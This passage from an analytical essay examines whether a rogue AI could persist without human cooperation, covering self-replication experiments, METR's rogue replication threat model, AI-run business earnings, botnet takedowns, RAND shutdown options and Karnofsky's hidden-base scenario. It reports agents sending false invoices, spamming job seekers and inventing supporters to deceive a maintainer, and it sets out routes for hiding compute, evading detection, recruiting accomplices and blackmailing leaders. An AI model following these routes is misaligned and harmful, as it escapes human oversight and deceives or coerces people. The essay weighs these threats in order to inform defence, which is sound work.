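where *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *b* is the number of bits that store each one. The table assumes a connection that carries one gigabit per second.

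| Model | Bits per parameter | Approximate size | Time to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 | 4 GB | 32 seconds |
| 27 billion parameters | 4 | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B, as Palisade copied it | About 8 | 119 GB | 16 minutes |
| 5 trillion parameters | 8 | 5,000 GB | 11 hours |

The later experiments largely answer the objection for small models. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about as much space as a film, and some of Palisade's agents avoided sending weights from the attacking machine by downloading them from a public website, although nobody had suggested it. The objection is still strong for the most capable models. A model with five trillion parameters would need at least 63 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights, and most organisations would soon notice an intruder using that much hardware. So for now, the models that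 can spread easily are much weaker than the ones that worry people most. The gap could narrow, since Qwen3.6-27B produced working copies more often than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B.

Air and colleagues agree that a replicating agent leaves visible signs, such as network scanning, unusual GPU use and the movement of very large files. But their agents moved files in several ways, and companies that work with AI routinely send models between machines, so the transfers might not stand out. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. At one hour per copy, a chain in which each copy made only one more could produce 240 copies in ten days, if it kept finding suitable machines.

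The ten-day figure may overstate how long this kind of attack would go unnoticed. Many intruders take care to stay quiet, which is harder for a program that keeps a GPU busy around the clock. The experiments don't settle this, because none had defenders, and Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would help their worm hide. Early detection is less likely on household devices, since hardly anyone monitors a television box, and its owner would expect it to download large files.

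Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the danger less new than it seems. Criminals had hijacked millions of household devices before any AI model could do so. An expert quoted by Live Science thinks the new element is the speed of improvement, with Anthropic's models going from 6 percent to 81 percent within 12 months. The Toronto worm may also differ in kind from earlier attacks, because it could exploit flaws that its creators had never told it about.

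### What more hosts provide

Copying itself to other machines would protect an AI against some failures that stop a single machine. At IBM's upper failure rate, 45 percent of servers would fail within a year if nobody repaired them. If an AI had copies on 20 such servers and the failures were independent, the chance of losing them all that year would be 0.45²⁰, or about one in nine million. Copies in several countries would also protect it against any one owner switching it off.

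A copy still needs the same things as the original. The Toronto worm spread to 20 existing machines, each of which would have continued to need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Replication therefore changes who maintains the AI but doesn't reduce the maintenance it needs. This may suit a replicator well while the economy is running normally. For example, a family that replaces a broken television box unknowingly supplies a new host. The replicator would keep spreading as long as it found hosts faster than people removed it from them.

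The failures of different copies are not independent if one event can cause them all. A regional blackout would stop every copy in the area that lacked backup power, and if the world stopped making chips, no copy could count on new hardware. Moving from data centres to homes would make an AI harder for people to switch off but more exposed to power failures, because a data centre may have several days of diesel, while a television box stops as soon as the mains fails.

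## Paying for compute and being cut off

An AI that has copied itself to somebody else's machine still has to stay there. If it rents the machine, it has to earn enough to pay the bill. If it has hijacked the machine, it has to go unnoticed or spread faster than people remove it.

### METR's model of rogue replication

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a 2024 METR post by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, describes a scenario in which no human controls a group of AI agents, perhaps because someone stole or released a model's weights. The agents earn money, buy compute to run more copies of themselves, and hide from the authorities. METR looked for a stage at which this would almost certainly fail and found none.

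METR considered business email compromise as a source of income for rogue agents. In this fraud, criminals pose as a supplier or a manager and persuade a company to send them money. METR estimated that rogue agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 percent of the market. This shows that the market is big enough, but not that agents could win that share from experienced criminals.

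The next stage is buying compute. An AI has no legal identity, which is a problem if the seller checks its customers. METR thought that agents could probably get past basic checks by using shell companies. They could also buy gaming GPUs from shops. METR estimated that these GPUs made up about 10 percent of the compute then available for running models. Compute has since become scarcer, which makes it easier for suppliers to turn away suspicious customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year rental of an H100 GPU rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that short-term rentals sold out.

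Income also limits growth. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, $300 million a year would rent about 14,600 GPUs, slightly fewer than Meta used to train Llama 3. That is enough to run very many agents, but the leading AI companies have far more GPUs.

To persist, the agents could spread their computing over many small sites. METR consulted specialists and concluded that the agents could probably hide most of these sites if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous.

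The lack of a decisive barrier is a fairly weak finding, because an agent would still have to get through every stage and keep doing so for months while people tried to stop it. METR also chose not to prioritise this threat, because it was unclear whether replication would play an important part in the harm AI agents do. An AI able to run a criminal business and hide from the police in several countries could perhaps do more damage inside the company that built it, where it would have more compute and already be trusted with access.

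### When a population of copies would grow

Suppose that each copy earns *y* dollars a day and costs *k* dollars a day to run, and that starting another copy costs *s* dollars. If the copies spend their whole surplus on expansion, each one starts (*y* − *k*) ÷ *s* new copies a day. If people remove a fraction *r* of the copies each day, the population grows only when

(*y* − *k*) ÷ *s* > *r*.

If a copy earns less than it costs to run, the left side is negative and the population shrinks even if nobody is looking for it. People can therefore fight such a population without finding any copies, by making compute more expensive or accounts harder to open.

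IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives Amazon's price for a server with eight H100s as $47.757 an hour, or $1,146 a day. Suppose that one copy occupies one server, and that opening an account requires a deposit of a week's rent, $8,023, which the AI loses when the provider closes the account. If a copy lasts 30 days on average, *r* is 1/30, and for the population to grow each copy must earn more than

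1,146 + 8,023 ÷ 30 ≈ $1,414 a day.

That is about $516,000 a year. The table shows the same calculation for cheaper servers and for providers that find the copies sooner. The lowest price, $1.49 per GPU-hour, also comes from IntuitionLabs. The median of $3.39 comes from *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), an article on the website of a GPU rental company.

| What the copy rents | Rent per day | Income needed if copies last 30 days | Income needed if copies last 7 days |
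|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s at Amazon's price | $1,146 | $1,414 | $2,292 |
| Eight H100s at the median price | $651 | $803 | $1,302 |
| Eight H100s at the lowest price | $286 | $353 | $572 |
| One H100 at the lowest price | $36 | $44 | $72 |

The deposit is an assumption, and several agents could share the rent because one server can answer many requests at once. The gap between the first and last rows is still large. A small model that fits on one GPU needs to earn about as much as a modest side job pays, while a copy that needs a whole server at Amazon's price has to earn more than most professionals do.

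### How much AI agents earn

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how, in late 2026, the AI testing company Andon Labs gave three leading models a chance to earn real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, and every business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. The models had to think of something to sell and find customers without human help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds.

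All 15 AI-run businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales, 11 of them Claude's, and took in $698, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, and made no sales, having concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable. Claude tried harder and lost an average of $203 per business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists results for individual businesses, such as Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503.

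The $698 comes to about $14.50 per business per day when spread over 15 businesses and 77 hours, which would not cover the cheapest single GPU in the table.

Dishonest methods did no better in an earlier experiment. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, had used about $2,800 worth of model time ($133 per agent per day) and had spent another $360 on purchases. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Muse put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours. The researchers voided all the invoices, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would eventually have paid.

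An AI called Mona manages a café in Stockholm. The café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the cost of running the model equals or exceeds its revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). Anthropic also found that its AI-run shop did badly financially in its first phase, when a single agent managed everything. It then gave that agent an AI boss.

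Models do better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finishes with an average of $15,515. Even if all of that were profit, it would be about $43 a day, slightly less than a copy running on one cheap GPU would need to earn each day to spread.

These results make a self-funding population look unlikely at present, but they have limits. Few human businesses make a profit in their first three days. The models also earn much more in other settings, since companies pay heavily for the programming they do. An escaped AI would have the same skills but no customers who trusted it, which is close to Grace's point about access to a society. A person who released the AI on purpose could also give it money, and a successful theft could pay for its compute for years.

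### Agents that leave the model behind

An agent can avoid most of these costs if it does not run its own model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, discusses this possibility for agents built with OpenClaw, a free harness that became very popular early that year. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another by describing its personality and aims. The model runs elsewhere, and the agent sends it requests over the internet.

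In the post's harmless example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud company's server. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login details to create the server, installs OpenClaw, copies its files across and starts the program. There are now two agents with the same personality. No weights have moved, and the upload takes about a second.

Such an agent is easy to copy because it depends on other people for even more than an AI with its own weights does. It needs a server and a model. Some companies offer small servers for free, but the model's provider expects payment. In a comment under *Personality Self-Replicators*, the post's author expects the first agents of this kind to use leading commercial models and later ones to run open-weight models themselves as these improve. The post compares the likely harm, mainly scams, spam and wasted computing, to that of computer viruses,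 and does not consider these agents a likely threat to humanity's existence.

The post raises evolution as a larger concern. An agent can edit its own files, so copies will start to differ, and those that are better at getting money or avoiding notice will leave more copies. This can happen even if no agent has a goal of surviving. Machines could then persist somewhat as organisms do without repairing or building anything, although the skill of the underlying model would still limit them.

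### Who can withdraw each kind of host

The machines an escaped AI might live on have different owners, and cutting it off means something different for each.

| Host | Who pays for it | Who can withdraw it | Harm to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial model used over the internet | The AI, or a person whose account it uses | The model's developer | Almost none if the developer blocks the right account |
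| A rented server | The AI or its backers | The cloud company, or a payment company that freezes the money | Little if the company closes one account |
| Hijacked household devices | The devices' owners | Each owner, and sometimes the manufacturer or internet provider | Little for each device, but there may be millions |

A model's developer has the most direct control over an agent, since it can refuse the agent's next request and leave it unable to think. But the developer has to recognise the agent's requests among those of ordinary customers, and an agent that is refused may switch to a competitor's model. If the agent moves to an open-weight model on a rented server, no developer can cut it off. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that cloud companies, model developers and payment companies all prepare to detect such agents, because the agents will be easiest to remove while there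 are few of them.

An AI must keep paying for rented servers, which helps anyone trying to stop it. If it loses its income, the cloud company will shut it down for non-payment without needing to know that the customer is an AI. With hijacked devices, the owners pay, so *k* is close to zero and a new copy costs the AI hardly any money. The hosts that an AI can most easily afford therefore also have the most scattered owners, though they have very little computing power, as Zhou and Freeman's television boxes showed.

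### What police achieved against botnets

Governments and companies have years of practice at removing unwanted programs from other people's machines. In 2021, agencies from eight countries seized the servers behind the Emotet botnet and made arrests, but *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that Emotet was spreading again within a year.

In August 2023, the FBI took control of the Qakbot botnet, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, and used the botnet's own channels to send the machines a program that removed the infection. The FBI announced no arrests, and Microsoft noticed new emails spreading Qakbot that December. After the Conficker worm appeared in 2008, companies and researchers blocked the web addresses where infected machines got their instructions. The worm's makers could no longer make much use of it, but hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected years later.

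In each case, the defenders attacked the channel the criminals used to give orders. This would also work against an AI worm directed from one server, such as the one in Zhou and Freeman's GLM-5.2 experiment. It would work much less well if every group of machines ran its own model and could choose its next steps without outside instructions. However, Emotet and Qakbot came back because people rebuilt them. An AI with no people helping it would have to rebuild itself from whatever copies survived.

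How long that would take depends on its growth rate. If a population doubles every *T* days and a takedown removes a fraction *f* of it, the survivors return to the original number after

*t* = *T* · log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f*)).

If the number of copies doubles every three days, a takedown that removed 99 percent of them would set the population back by about 20 days. This assumes that the surviving copies can find new hosts as easily as before, which would be wrong if the defenders had also fixed the flaws that let the AI in. Still, a single operation may have little lasting effect, because it cuts the number of copies only once, while the growth condition depends on the rate at which people remove them every day.

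Defenders may not need to remove a botnet completely, however. A botnet that loses 99 percent of its machines also loses 99 percent of its computing power, and steady pressure could keep it too small to do much harm.

### RAND's options for a worldwide emergency

If an AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, governments might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly on its own. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and assumes an unusually difficult opponent that can already function without human maintainers.

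| Option | Intended effect on the AI | Damage to people | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | The electromagnetic pulse destroys chips or their power supply | Widespread loss of electricity and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings may protect the chips |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies can no longer spread or coordinate | Disruption to banking, industry, traffic control and emergency services | The AI may find other routes |
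| Releasing another AI against it | The second AI deletes the copies or uses up their compute | Probably the least, unless people lose control of the second AI | The idea is still speculative |

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces a pulse that can induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, which can ruin small electronic components. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the pulse to a tenth, and many data centres are similar. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack. The pulse would probably damage the electricity grid more than well-protected chips, so it might hurt hospitals and water supplies more than the AI.

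The internet has no single off switch. Governments could disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. However, stored copies of the address list would keep many websites working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Governments could also make the largest network companies stop announcing routes for traffic, but many of these companies are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Some connections would survive, since there are more than a thousand exchange points and several hundred undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks.

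Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, because its copies would remain on the machines they were on. People would then have to organise the search for those copies without the internet.

Vermeer thinks the third option is relatively more likely to work. One version would be a program that spreads widely and uses up the processing time the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. This second program would have a large advantage if its makers could run it on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find compute on scattered devices. But it might be hard to control if it were independent enough to win, and strict limits might make it lose.

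Here the rogue AI's dependence on people does help people, because they can give their own AI the best machines and the most reliable power. A blackout or an internet shutdown sacrifices part of that advantage because it damages the infrastructure both sides use.

### Finding the system and affording the loss

People have to know what is behind an attack before they can cut it off. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise that simulated a meeting of senior American security officials after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. One key need that emerged was to establish who was responsible, since this would shape the international response. A government that blamed a rival country might retaliate against that country while the AI kept operating.

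A small AI population on scattered devices is hard to find but has little computing power. A population large enough to run many copies of a leading model needs thousands of good GPUs, so it is easier to find through its purchases, electricity bills and network traffic. But it may share data centres with banks and hospitals, and shutting down those data centres would also harm the people who rely on them.

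*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, describes what might happen if nobody acted early enough. In it, about 100,000 rogue AIs are operating by November 2026, most of them trying to earn money. Governments could eliminate them all only by shutting down most of the world's data centres, which would cost too much, so they concentrate on the most harmful ones and tolerate the rest. Nobody had publicly reported a population like that by early December 2026, and GPU rental prices help explain why. At $2.35 an hour for one GPU each, 100,000 copies would need about $2 billion a year, several times what METR thought they might make from 5% of the email fraud market.

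The scenario's reasoning about shutdown is more convincing than the date it gives. Every copy of the system depends on human technicians and power stations that everyone else depends on too. This dependence protects people only to the extent that they can find the system and do without whatever it is using. Some people may also want to keep the system running, which would make it harder to cut off.

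Preparation can reduce the harm done by a shutdown. Vermeer argues that governments should agree on plans with other countries and with companies before a crisis, so that they could respond locally and together instead of using worldwide measures. For example, a government can much more easily order a data centre to shut down if the hospital nearby can work for a week without an outside network.

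## Getting people to do the physical work

An AI whose owners had turned against it would need other people to rent buildings, install servers and carry things. It could pay, persuade, deceive or threaten them. It could also ally with people who expected to gain from its success.

### Karnofsky's hidden headquarters

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems could win a conflict with humanity without being superintelligent. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and sets aside why such systems would want to overthrow people. Because training a model takes far more computation than running it, he estimates that the computing power used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10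 percent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to run more.

Karnofsky accepts that if the copies rebelled openly, people could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. The copies would therefore behave well while they secretly acquired a base. Human allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities would have trouble telling who really controlled them. The AI systems there could earn money, recruit more allies and build robots and weapons, until governments hesitated to attack the base, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

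A base with a thousandth of the original computing power could still run several hundred thousand copies of the AI. The weakest step in this argument is making the base secure. Karnofsky thinks a large AI population "would likely be able to find some way" to do this and lists several possibilities, but does not estimate how likely any of them is to work. Until the robots were ready, the base would need electricity, deliveries and repairs. Its helpers would have to keep working for months or years, and those who knew the truth would have to keep it secret.

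### Errands and shop work

AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks through RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026. WIRED counted more than 518,000 people signed up by the middle of that month, according to Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*. Semafor puts the number of job ads at more than 11,000, or about one for every 47 people. The jobs included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

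Many of the jobs were not completed. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned no money. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 job collecting a parcel from the post office, which attracted 30 applicants but remained undone. RentAHuman has since moved on to longer projects. Its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions a laundromat managed by an AI.

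Andon Labs' experiments involve steadier work. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI running the lab's Stockholm café advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) adds that the AI arranged the café's electricity and internet connection and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. The AI was much worse at routine management. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and sometimes ordered bread so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

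At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, an AI manager called Luna hired two full-time workers. One was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. Luna then recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

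These cases show that an AI can find people to run errands and work ordinary shifts, and that those people will take instructions from it. The cases don't show that people would do dangerous work for an AI, stay for years without a human company guaranteeing their wages, or knowingly help it against other people.

An AI could avoid asking people to be disloyal by hiding what the work was for. It could ask one person to receive a parcel and another to take it to a laboratory, and neither would need to know what was inside. A careful AI would not post an ad asking someone to "synthesize viral DNA", Semafor's joking example. Deception becomes harder as a job gets longer, because landlords, suppliers and inspectors ask questions and workers talk to each other. In AISI's hacking test, an agent invented supporters to win over a software maintainer, but this failed.

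### What persuasion experiments have measured

If helpers have to know what they are doing, the AI must persuade them. Most experiments on persuasion by AI concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a written message from the same model. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, though methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to the effect.

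Actions are closer to what an AI would need from a recruit. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions and counted only those who entered their name and email address on a separate website. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI competed with elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional charity canvassers.

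The participants in those studies had agreed to a conversation in which the AI argued openly for something. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

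| Study | What the AI tried to do | Effect compared with a control group |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Change a political opinion | 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, for one version of GPT-4o |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (April 2026) | Get people to sign a petition | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signed, in two experiments |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) | Change a political opinion | 13.9 points, against 8.3 for elite debaters |
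| Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) | Get people to donate from a £1 bonus | 21 pence more, against 7 pence more for canvassers |
| Velez and colleagues | Change a political opinion covertly over eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question |
| Velez and colleagues | Change the same opinion in one open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points |

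The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while they took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. An AI recruiting people by text message would not be limited to human speed or length.

The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. An AI would therefore have to keep persuading a long-term helper, which would take few resources as long as the helper kept listening.

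Velez and colleagues' result is the most reassuring for anyone worried about secret mass persuasion. The chatbot found a chance to mention basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people assigned to it never saw it do so. Those who did see it changed their minds only a little, and the group as a whole rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did. But an AI looking for ten accomplices wouldn't need to shift average opinion, and could ignore everyone who was unconvinced. In the petition study, the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that the AI would look for accomplices among people already sympathetic to its aims.

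Signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk. Nobody in these experiments gave up a job, broke the law or hid anything from friends. The results make it plausible that an AI could get many people to take a small first step, but the experiments did not measure how many would continue as the requests became more serious.

### Accomplices, threats and allies

Every attempt to recruit someone knowingly carries a risk that the person will report it. Suppose that each person an AI approaches agrees with probability *p*, and that someone who refuses reports the approach with probability *r*. If people decide independently, the chance of recruiting *k* helpers before anyone reports it is

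[*p* ÷ (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*))]^*k*.

An AI could secretly recruit a small cell much more easily than a workforce. If one person in ten agrees to help, which is a generous assumption for a crime, and one refusal in a hundred leads to a report, the AI has a 92 percent chance of recruiting its first helper without being reported. The chance falls to 42 percent for ten helpers and about 0.02 percent for a hundred. Helpers who change their minds later would lower these figures further. However, a report doesn't always lead to action, as OpenAI's early warnings about its own agents showed, so the AI might survive several.

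Karnofsky also suggests that an AI could use blackmail and other threats, particularly against political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AI systems. One such person might be more useful to an AI than a hundred manual workers. The persuasion experiments did not test threats, and an ethics board would be unlikely to allow such a test. A threatened person has strong reasons to obey for now but also to look for a way out, so coercion seems better suited to getting a password or a signature than years of skilled maintenance.

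An open alliance with a government would avoid much of this trouble. Karnofsky mentions that AI systems might make a deal with a government to help them defend territory. If the police and army are on the AI's side, a worried electrician has nobody to report it to, and the base can use the country's power stations and ordinary workers. This seems a more credible way to secure a base than relying on a secret network of individuals. The government would have to believe that it could control the AI or trust its promises, and it might be wrong. It would also have to withstand pressure from other countries and, unless it had its own chip industry, keep trading with some of them.

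### Thousands of workers or tens of millions

Keeping a base running is a much smaller job than running an economy that can replace its own chips. In the Asterisk interview on self-sufficient AI, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how many people the larger job would take. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that machines could manage without people within ten years, while Lee expects that to take about 50 years.

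Cotra considers an earlier stage, when a thousand people without special training might be enough. They would wear head cameras, and an AI would instruct them through earpieces. Cotra assumes that millions of robots would do most of the physical work and people would do the rest, as in today's most automated factories, where people still pick things up and put them down.

Lee agrees that an AI could direct people this way a decade or more before robots could affordably replace them, but thinks it would need far more people, probably tens of millions. Workers would have to repair mining equipment, climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawl through narrow spaces to connect them. A robot might do 99 percent of a job, but a person would still have to be on site to do the rest, and a worker in Taiwan cannot help at a mine in Chile. Lee is unsure of the number and at one point allows for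 anything from millions to hundreds of millions.

The number of people an AI needs depends heavily on how spread out the work is. Suppose an AI-run economy needs the physical labour of 10 million people and robots do 99 percent of it, leaving work for 100,000 people. If that work is spread over 500,000 sites, and each site needs one person on hand for each of three daily shifts, the economy needs 1.5 million people, most of whom spend most of their time waiting. For Cotra's figure of thousands to hold, an AI would have to concentrate its industry in a few places or have robots good enough to leave most sites unattended. Nobody has designed such an economy in enough detail to show that it would work.

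Lee also doubts that people would put up with such a life, and hopes they wouldn't. The baristas in Stockholm already take orders from an AI over a messaging app, so an AI boss alone may not make people refuse. But the baristas can leave for another café, and the people in Lee's example could not leave a society run by an AI. If Lee is right about how many workers an AI would need, it could not recruit them in secret, and they would have considerable power if they acted together. A thousand untrained people would have much less power, because the AI could easily replace any of them.

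### Losing influence without a plot

Tens of millions of people could keep doing this work without joining a conspiracy, as long as their usual employers kept paying them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future this way even if no AI schemed to take it.

Their argument starts with why economies and governments serve people. One reason is deliberate action, such as voting, boycotts and strikes. Another, which they consider easier to overlook, is that these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on security forces whose members might refuse an order. This dependence gives the powerful a reason, whatever they think of ordinary people, to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

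AI could remove that reason one sensible decision at a time. Suppose a freight company cuts its costs by letting an AI choose its routes and suppliers. Its competitors have to do the same or lose customers. Soon no manager understands the whole system well enough to overrule it, and a company that insisted on human approval for every decision would be too slow. Meanwhile, the government collects more of its taxes from AI companies and less from wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention.

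They also argue that the obvious remedies may shift the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI profits and give everyone an income, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could use their profits to lobby against regulation. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

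During most of this process, people would keep supplying the AI with electricity, chips and repairs because they were paid to. Companies and countries could still pull Fix's plug, but each would lose by being the first to do so.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory treats people as "relatively static onlookers" and includes many feedback loops that make the problem worse but none that limit it. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, for example, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička expects conflict between people who lose out because of AI and an "AI-loyalist" bloc whose jobs and profits depend on it, and expects the results to differ between countries.

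This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth, worldwide decline, but it is less effective against the mechanism itself. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood strike put pressure on the studios because they still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this need will disappear. The historical cases show that people resist, but not that they can win once employers no longer need them.

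The theory is weaker on whether everyone would lose influence. When wages disappear, the income goes to the machines' owners, who at first are people. If the AI systems kept following the owners' instructions, a small group of owners and officials might become very powerful. The owners would lose control too only if the AI systems served them badly in ways they failed to notice or correct, or if competition forced them into choices that none of them wanted.

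### Whether a strike would still work

At present, people could stop AI by withdrawing their labour, but the effect would depend on which workers stopped. If only data centre technicians went on strike, little would happen at first. At IBM's hardware failure rates, a data centre would lose between 6 and 14 percent of its machines in three months, assuming every failure was permanent. If chip factory workers went on strike, existing systems would keep running but could not grow. Power station staff could have an immediate effect, but a general strike would hurt homes and hospitals first.

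A useful strike would therefore have to be selective, such as technicians refusing to work on one company's machines. Workers would have to know which system is dangerous, agree that it is, and trust each other to hold out. If the AI had deceived them, they would see no reason to strike.

Robots lag behind software, so technicians, electricians and miners will probably keep their leverage longer than programmers and accountants. But they may not want to use it, because a shortage of technicians raises their pay, which gives them a reason to side with Jedlička's loyalists. Accountants who have lost their jobs to AI have a stronger motive to strike, but they have no work left to withhold.

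## What parasites show about harm and dependence

An AI that gets its electricity, chips and repairs from people depends on them somewhat as a parasite depends on its host. Viruses are the extreme case. Outside a cell, a virus particle has no metabolism, so it takes in no food and repairs nothing. It can reproduce only by entering a cell, whose machinery then builds new particles from the cell's materials. Biologists call a virus an obligate parasite because it harms its host and cannot reproduce without one. Smallpox, which is caused by a virus, killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, although Fix's breakfast test implies that viruses should be harmless.

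Smallpox cannot sustain itself without human cells, yet it can do serious harm, so dependence alone does not make something harmless. This does not show that AI is dangerous, because people can cut the power to a server, and a patient has no similar way to shut down infected cells.

A better argument from dependence is that a parasite does badly if it destroys what it lives on. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a LessWrong post, applies this to AI. It calls the relationship between AI systems and people symbiotic and says that AI systems would be committing "mass suicide" if they exterminated humanity, since nobody would be left to supply their electricity. The Noema essay relies on the same idea when it describes a superintelligence that protects people as people protect plants.

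### The trade-off between harm and spread

Biologists once reasoned this way about germs. *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases* recounts that the pathologist Theobald Smith argued that very harmful strains would die out because killing the host hinders their spread. Many biologists concluded that parasites become harmless given enough time. Around 1980, Roy Anderson and Robert May replaced this view with a model in which natural selection favours the strain that spreads best, regardless of its effect on the host.

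The model measures success by R₀, the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when everyone else is still susceptible:

R₀ = βN ÷ (μ + α + γ).

Here *N* is the number of hosts and β is the rate at which an infected host infects each of them. An infection ends when the host dies naturally (at rate μ), dies from the parasite (at rate α), or recovers (at rate γ). Biologists call α the parasite's virulence.

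If nothing else changed with α, the best strain would be harmless. But a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host often becomes both more infectious and more damaging. Suppose that β grows as the square root of α, so that a strain has to be four times as deadly to spread twice as fast. A small increase in α then raises the top of the fraction by a proportion 1 ÷ 2α and the bottom by 1 ÷ (μ + α + γ). R₀ is highest where the two are equal, which happens when

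α = μ + γ.

The table takes μ as 0.01 a day and γ as 0.09, and sets βN at 2√α.

| Virulence α, per day | New infections per day | Average length of infection | R₀ | Share of infected hosts killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 9.1 days | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.025 | 0.32 | 8 days | 2.5 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 5 days | 3.2 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 1.26 | 2 days | 2.5 | 80% |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.9 days | 1.8 | 91% |

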